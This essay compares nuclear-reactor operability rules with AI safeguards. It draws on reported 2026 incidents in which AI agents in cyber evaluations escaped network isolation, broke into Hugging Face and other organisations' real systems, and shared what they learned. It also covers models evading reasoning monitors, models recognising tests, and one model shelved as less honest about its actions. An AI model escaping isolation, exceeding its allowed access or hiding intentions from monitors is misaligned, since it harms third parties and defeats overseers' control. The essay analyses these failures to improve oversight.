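Functional-safety engineers face a smaller version of the problem when a machine uses a trained model, for example to spot a person near a robot arm. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, sorts such uses by how much the AI affects safety and by whether existing safety standards can cover the technology. Where they can't cover it fully, engineers may need extra measures, such as a conventional device that monitors the AI and stops the machine if it leaves a safe range. The report gives only guidance, and the two standards bodies have been working on requirements in a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The conventional monitor works because engineers can specify the safe range in advance, as a maximum speed or a minimum distance. Developers of a general-purpose model can't define a dangerous answer about biology with such a simple limit, so their monitor is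 usually another trained model that also needs testing.

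## Deciding whether an AI safeguard in use still works

When a developer certifies a model for release, it uses the tests done so far to predict how the safeguards will perform afterwards. Operability means that the safeguards work now, and new evidence can reopen that question at any time.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff internally using a model trained for long-running tasks saw failures that tests before deployment had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring that follows the whole sequence of the model's actions before restoring limited access. OpenAI concluded that a useful test has to resemble real use, including how long the model works on a task.

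### Five questions about a safeguard

An operator who doubts a reactor safeguard can look up what it has to do, when staff last tested it, who decides whether it has failed, how long the plant may keep running and how to determine when the failure began. AI developers now have answers to some of these questions. OpenAI wrote many of its answers after a containment failure in July 2026.

Isolation has the clearest function. In November, OpenAI described training its frontier models with no live internet access. Teams of its strongest models continuously try to get online, escape, or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from, and any success means the barrier has failed. The function of monitoring is vaguer. A monitor should notice deception, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards, but OpenAI's August documents don't set a minimum share it must catch.

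OpenAI's deadlines come closest to those in a reactor licence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system designed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively, within another 30 minutes, that the alert is false.

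A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. Once ordered, a central control can halt the output of research workloads within 35 seconds, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November post. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on the same post, adds that training work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, so that failure does not require a half-hour decision.

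Under the NRC's rules, plant operators declare equipment inoperable and then investigate during the completion time, whereas OpenAI's responders investigate before anyone declares a failure. The practical effect is similar because unresolved doubt leads to a pause in both cases.

Anthropic's answers come from its scaling policy and from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its disclosure of 30 July.

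| Question | US reactor | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a specified function? | Yes, in the plant's licensing basis | Clear for isolation; no minimum detection rate for monitoring | A "strong argument" against misuse before release; no internet access in most cyber tests |
| Is there a periodic test? | Surveillance tests at set intervals | Continuous red-teaming and automated probes | A Risk Report every three to six months; wider monitoring of test transcripts promised in July |
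| Who declares a failure? | The senior reactor operator on shift | The teams that receive the alert can stop a run; in August the company was still clarifying who decides | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide on releases; the July disclosure names nobody for test environments |
| Is there a required action with a deadline? | Yes, often within hours or days | Pause within 30 minutes of a severe alert unless it is shown to be false | No fixed deadline in the July disclosure, though cyber tests stopped the same day |
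| Is there a rule for dating a failure? | The discovery date, unless firm evidence points to an earlier one | None in its incident reports, which reconstruct dates from logs | None in its July disclosure, which takes dates from transcripts |

Google DeepMind also gives such decisions to groups. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of developers' policies, quotes the company's framework, under which response plans go to bodies such as its AGI Safety Council for approval. Even with an approved plan, somebody has to be on duty when the alert arrives.

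### Test environments that were not isolated

Before release, Anthropic puts its models through hacking exercises to find out what they could do if misused. It leaves off the filters and monitoring that protect the public version, because they would hide the models' real ability. The isolation of the test environment must then also provide the protection that the filters and monitoring normally would. Similarly, a nuclear plant depends entirely on one safety train when it takes the other out of service.

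In the July disclosure, Anthropic reported that some environments run by its testing partner Irregular had live internet access without either company knowing, although Anthropic had told the models they had none. In six test runs, models broke into the real systems of three organisations, mostly after misidentifying those systems as part of the exercise.

Simply trying to reach the internet from inside the environment before the exercise began could have revealed the fault, since the attempt should have failed. Anthropic lists careful validation of every internet path among the measures that would have helped, along with live monitoring of logs and closer reading of transcripts. Validation is the best of these because it tests the barrier directly and can find an open path before a model uses it, while logs and transcripts can reveal the path only afterward.

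The exercises were poor tests of isolation. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found break-ins in about 1 in 23,500. If break-ins had been equally likely in every run, a check of 10,000 runs would have had about a 65% chance of finding none. Most runs probably did little to test the barrier, because a model that can solve its exercise as intended doesn't need to go outside it. The instruction that there was no internet access didn't prove isolation either, just as the lights at Browns Ferry that still showed an open valve didn't prove the valve was open.

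The earliest break-ins date from April, and Anthropic began its review on 23 July, so the barrier had been open for at least 12 weeks. It may have been open longer, because the transcripts can date only the first break-in, and somebody could have misconfigured the environment well before a model exploited it. Under the NRC's discovery rule, the April transcripts would count as firm evidence that the failure began before 23 July. Counting from the last good test would be impossible if nobody had ever tested the isolation properly.

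Anthropic started the review only because OpenAI had disclosed an escape of its own. It then acted quickly, stopping all its cyber evaluations on the first day, identifying the three incidents the next day, and notifying Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed the break-ins.

The models' own restraint was the last protection left, and it was unreliable. The oldest of the three models recognised that its target was real and carried on. Another suspected that it was on the real internet, then convinced itself that it wasn't. The newest stopped, but only after breaking in. Anthropic sees a hopeful pattern but rightly warns that three uncontrolled cases can't establish it.

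### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's failure was harder to prevent, because its models exploited previously unknown flaws instead of an open path. But OpenAI had more warning. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report from OpenAI describe what staff had noticed before then:

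| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and some disallowed internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents misusing a shared service during a cyber evaluation | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
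| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of that service | Staff rebuilt it, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the evaluation that day |

The NRC's presumption that equipment is operable holds only "absent contrary information". If a barrier exists to keep agents off the internet, an agent on the internet is clear contrary information. The isolation had failed by late May, and the remaining questions were how it failed and how far the agents could get.

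On 27 June, responders already knew that the agents were using an improvised message board, but the advice was that stopping was "not required". That advice put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to stop, as the second vote on Davis-Besse did. Hacking was a poor alarm for the on-call staff because the exercise asked models to hack. They would have needed a clear limit between hacking the target and attacking the systems around it.

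The restart on 7 July raises another familiar problem, testing after a repair. Three early attempts to get past the rebuilt barrier failed on 6 July, but about 35 hours later agents were on the internet again. Even for a diesel generator, three passed tests would show only that the probability of failure is below 63%, at 95% confidence. These agents were also sharing what they had learned, so a barrier that stopped one attempt might not stop the next.

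OpenAI also had monitors that check models' written reasoning, known as the chain of thought. It used them on many training runs but not on these evaluations. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI had used hindsight from the incident to improve the monitor in its review, so the incident may no longer be an independent test.

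Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's technical report that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI wrote in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report, published the same day, it wrote that they "could have".

When this failure was discovered depends on whose knowledge counts. If the alert of 19 July counts as the discovery, the isolation had been failing without a full response for 54 days, counting from the first internet access through the shared service on 26 May. If the discovery came when an employee first saw an agent online, the company knew of the failure almost from the start and let it continue for nearly eight weeks. Nuclear plants reduce this ambiguity by having the senior operator on shift decide whether equipment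 is operable, so staff know whom to tell.

### Pauses and the evidence for ending them

After linking its agents to the break-in, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August.

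The second trigger for the summer slowdown was OpenAI's preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for cyber capability. This resembles the discovery of the Shoreline fault near Diablo Canyon, when nothing had happened to the plant's equipment but engineers learned that it might have to withstand more shaking.

For the largest run, OpenAI wanted to assess models' behaviour in smaller training runs, validate its safeguards and collect more evidence of alignment, meaning that a model behaves as its developers intend. Other workloads had to move to environments with stronger isolation and monitoring. These requirements are sensible, and the August posts describe the work OpenAI did before restarting, but neither post specifies what result would have kept a run on hold.

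Even a shutdown needs to be checked for completeness. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using the family of models mainly responsible for the break-in were shut down. On 29 July, OpenAI shut down another version from the same family that the earlier shutdown had missed.

On 20 September, a month after OpenAI had described its stricter controls, a research model in training found a gap in the network isolation and gained limited internet access. IT之家 reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The barrier had failed again, but OpenAI responded far more cautiously than in June, when staff let the evaluation continue.

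Some of the other pauses in 2026 had nothing to do with a failed barrier. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was less honest about its own actions than its predecessor. OpenAI described this as separate from the September pause. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, Anthropic said that its six-week delay in starting to train new models was unrelated to any safety incident. An announcement that a developer has paused training is much less informative than a plant's declaration that a pump is inoperable, which identifies the equipment in doubt.

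### Relying on a monitor that sees less

The monitors OpenAI extended after July depend partly on what models write while they reason. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it.

Monitoring appears to be getting weaker as a safeguard. InfoCom reports that OpenAI has found models harder to monitor as they become more capable. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors, according to the discussion of its release. OpenAI still monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings.

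Nuclear rules allow a plant to rely on degraded equipment, such as a worn pump, if the equipment can still do its job. Suppose a safety analysis required a monitor to catch at least 90% of attempted escapes, and its measured catch rate fell from 98% with one model to 93% with the next. The monitor would be degraded but still operable, although it would miss three and a half times as many attempts. Without the 90% requirement, there would be no way to decide whether 93% was good enough.

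OpenAI evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, so it can compare scores from one model to the next, just as an inspector can compare a diesel's bearing temperatures from test to test. A steady decline in the scores would be a reason to reassess the monitor, even if every score still met the requirement.

Written reasoning is also a risky proxy, because a model that leaves its intentions out of its reasoning produces a normal-looking record. OpenAI partly addresses this by starting its monitoring with classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity, then examining the model's actions as well as its reasoning in later stages. The company estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors. The extra layers are a reasonable compensatory measure if they can catch what the written reasoning leaves out, which would have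 to be tested separately.

OpenAI expanded its monitoring because the July incident had shown that isolation alone was not enough. If monitoring is now weakening too, the company is relying on two degraded safeguards to back each other up, which may be adequate but is weaker than having two sound ones.

A proposal from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, could eventually supply the missing requirement. According to InfoCom, they want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on monitoring. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare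 between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's own figures.

### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would amount to a full safety case. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of what the company recommends:

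- Remove flawed tasks from the training data, and penalise models for exploiting the test environment.
- Track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress.
- Keep a model's reasoning hidden from the automated graders that reward it, so that training doesn't teach it to evade monitoring.
- Attack the sandbox, and every service the model could touch, using versions of the model taken from the training run itself.
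- Store transcripts so that nobody can alter them.
- Monitor runs live, with alerts that page a person on call and can pause a run automatically.

Using saved versions of the model from the training run to attack the sandbox is a particularly good idea, because the test becomes harder as the model becomes more capable. The test can still lag behind the model, since a version saved last week may be weaker than the one training today. Protected transcripts would help investigators work out when a failure occurred.

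IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under the proposal, several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the affected run would pause automatically.

Vetoes put the burden of proof on those who want to continue. At Davis-Besse, three staff members who favoured a shutdown lost to the majority, whereas under a veto rule one reviewer could stop a run. If three reviewers each independently recognised 60% of dangerous runs, at least one would veto about 94% of them. If each also wrongly vetoed 5% of safe runs, about 14% of safe runs would stop needlessly. The protection would be weaker in practice because all three would read the same document and could miss the same problems.

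Senior managers responsible for a run would also be judged in their performance reviews on its safety case and on the response to any incident. This would give them a reason to take safety seriously, but it could also tempt them to avoid calling something an incident, so it would help if somebody else made that decision.

Feakins and colleagues criticised developers for writing safety cases only after training, and OpenAI's proposal would partly address that objection. But its guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out internal and public deployment. Mowshowitz doesn't know whether the measures would be enough, but thinks full implementation would put the industry "miles ahead" of current practice.

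### How far the comparison holds

A standby diesel generator can be broken for a month before anyone notices. Many AI safeguards, such as request filters, run constantly, but a filter's failures often aren't noticed much sooner, because the filter classifies the harmful requests it misses as harmless. Isolation is more like the diesel, since nothing tests it until a model tries to get out.

Constant use does make testing easier. Suppose a faulty update raises a filter's miss rate from 1% to 10%. If the developer adds 100 known harmful requests to the traffic each day and sets an alarm for five or more misses, it will sound on about 98% of days after the update and about one day in 290 before it. Unlike a diesel test, this causes no wear and doesn't take the safeguard out of service. But a filter could pass this test every day while failing against a new jailbreak, until somebody added that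 jailbreak to the test.

A passed test also goes out of date much faster. Suppose people or models find a new way past a safeguard every two months on average. Thirty days after a clean test, there is about a 39% chance that the safeguard has failed. For a diesel with one latent failure every ten years, the chance is about 0.8%. The two-month figure is plausible, since agents got past OpenAI's network isolation at least three times between late May and late September.

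In its technical report, OpenAI accepts that establishing a security guarantee once isn't enough, because several unrelated changes can together open a gap within days. The presumption of operability therefore needs to be narrower for AI. It could lapse whenever a developer changes the model or its environment, or someone publishes a relevant new attack, even if nothing has visibly gone wrong.

Some people would go further and argue that nuclear rules don't transfer at all. A reactor's safety analysis lists the accidents its safeguards must handle, and AI developers have no comparable list. OpenAI treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star", and doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. For example, it had not expected agents from separate tests to cooperate. Research systems also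 change too quickly for a regulator to review every change as it would at a plant. A company that stops alone puts itself at a disadvantage without knowing whether its competitors apply similar standards, a complaint OpenAI made about its own pause.

These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can certify an AI safeguard against every future attack. They are weaker objections to operability rules, which mostly concern what to do when evidence of a failure appears. On 27 June, responders could see without a complete list of possible accidents that agents were communicating when they were supposed to be isolated. They needed a rule that this counted as a failure, and a person with the duty to declare it.

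Stopping is also simpler for an AI developer than for a reactor operator, who must keep cooling the reactor after shutdown. Like a parked aircraft, a halted training run costs money and delays work, but it needs no cooling. The developer can therefore justify stopping on weaker evidence.

The nuclear deadlines would be far too long for AI safeguards. In July, the agents' first confirmed access to confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems came about 76 hours after they returned to the internet. The NRC's 1980 model specifications allowed almost as long, 72 hours, for repairing a diesel generator.
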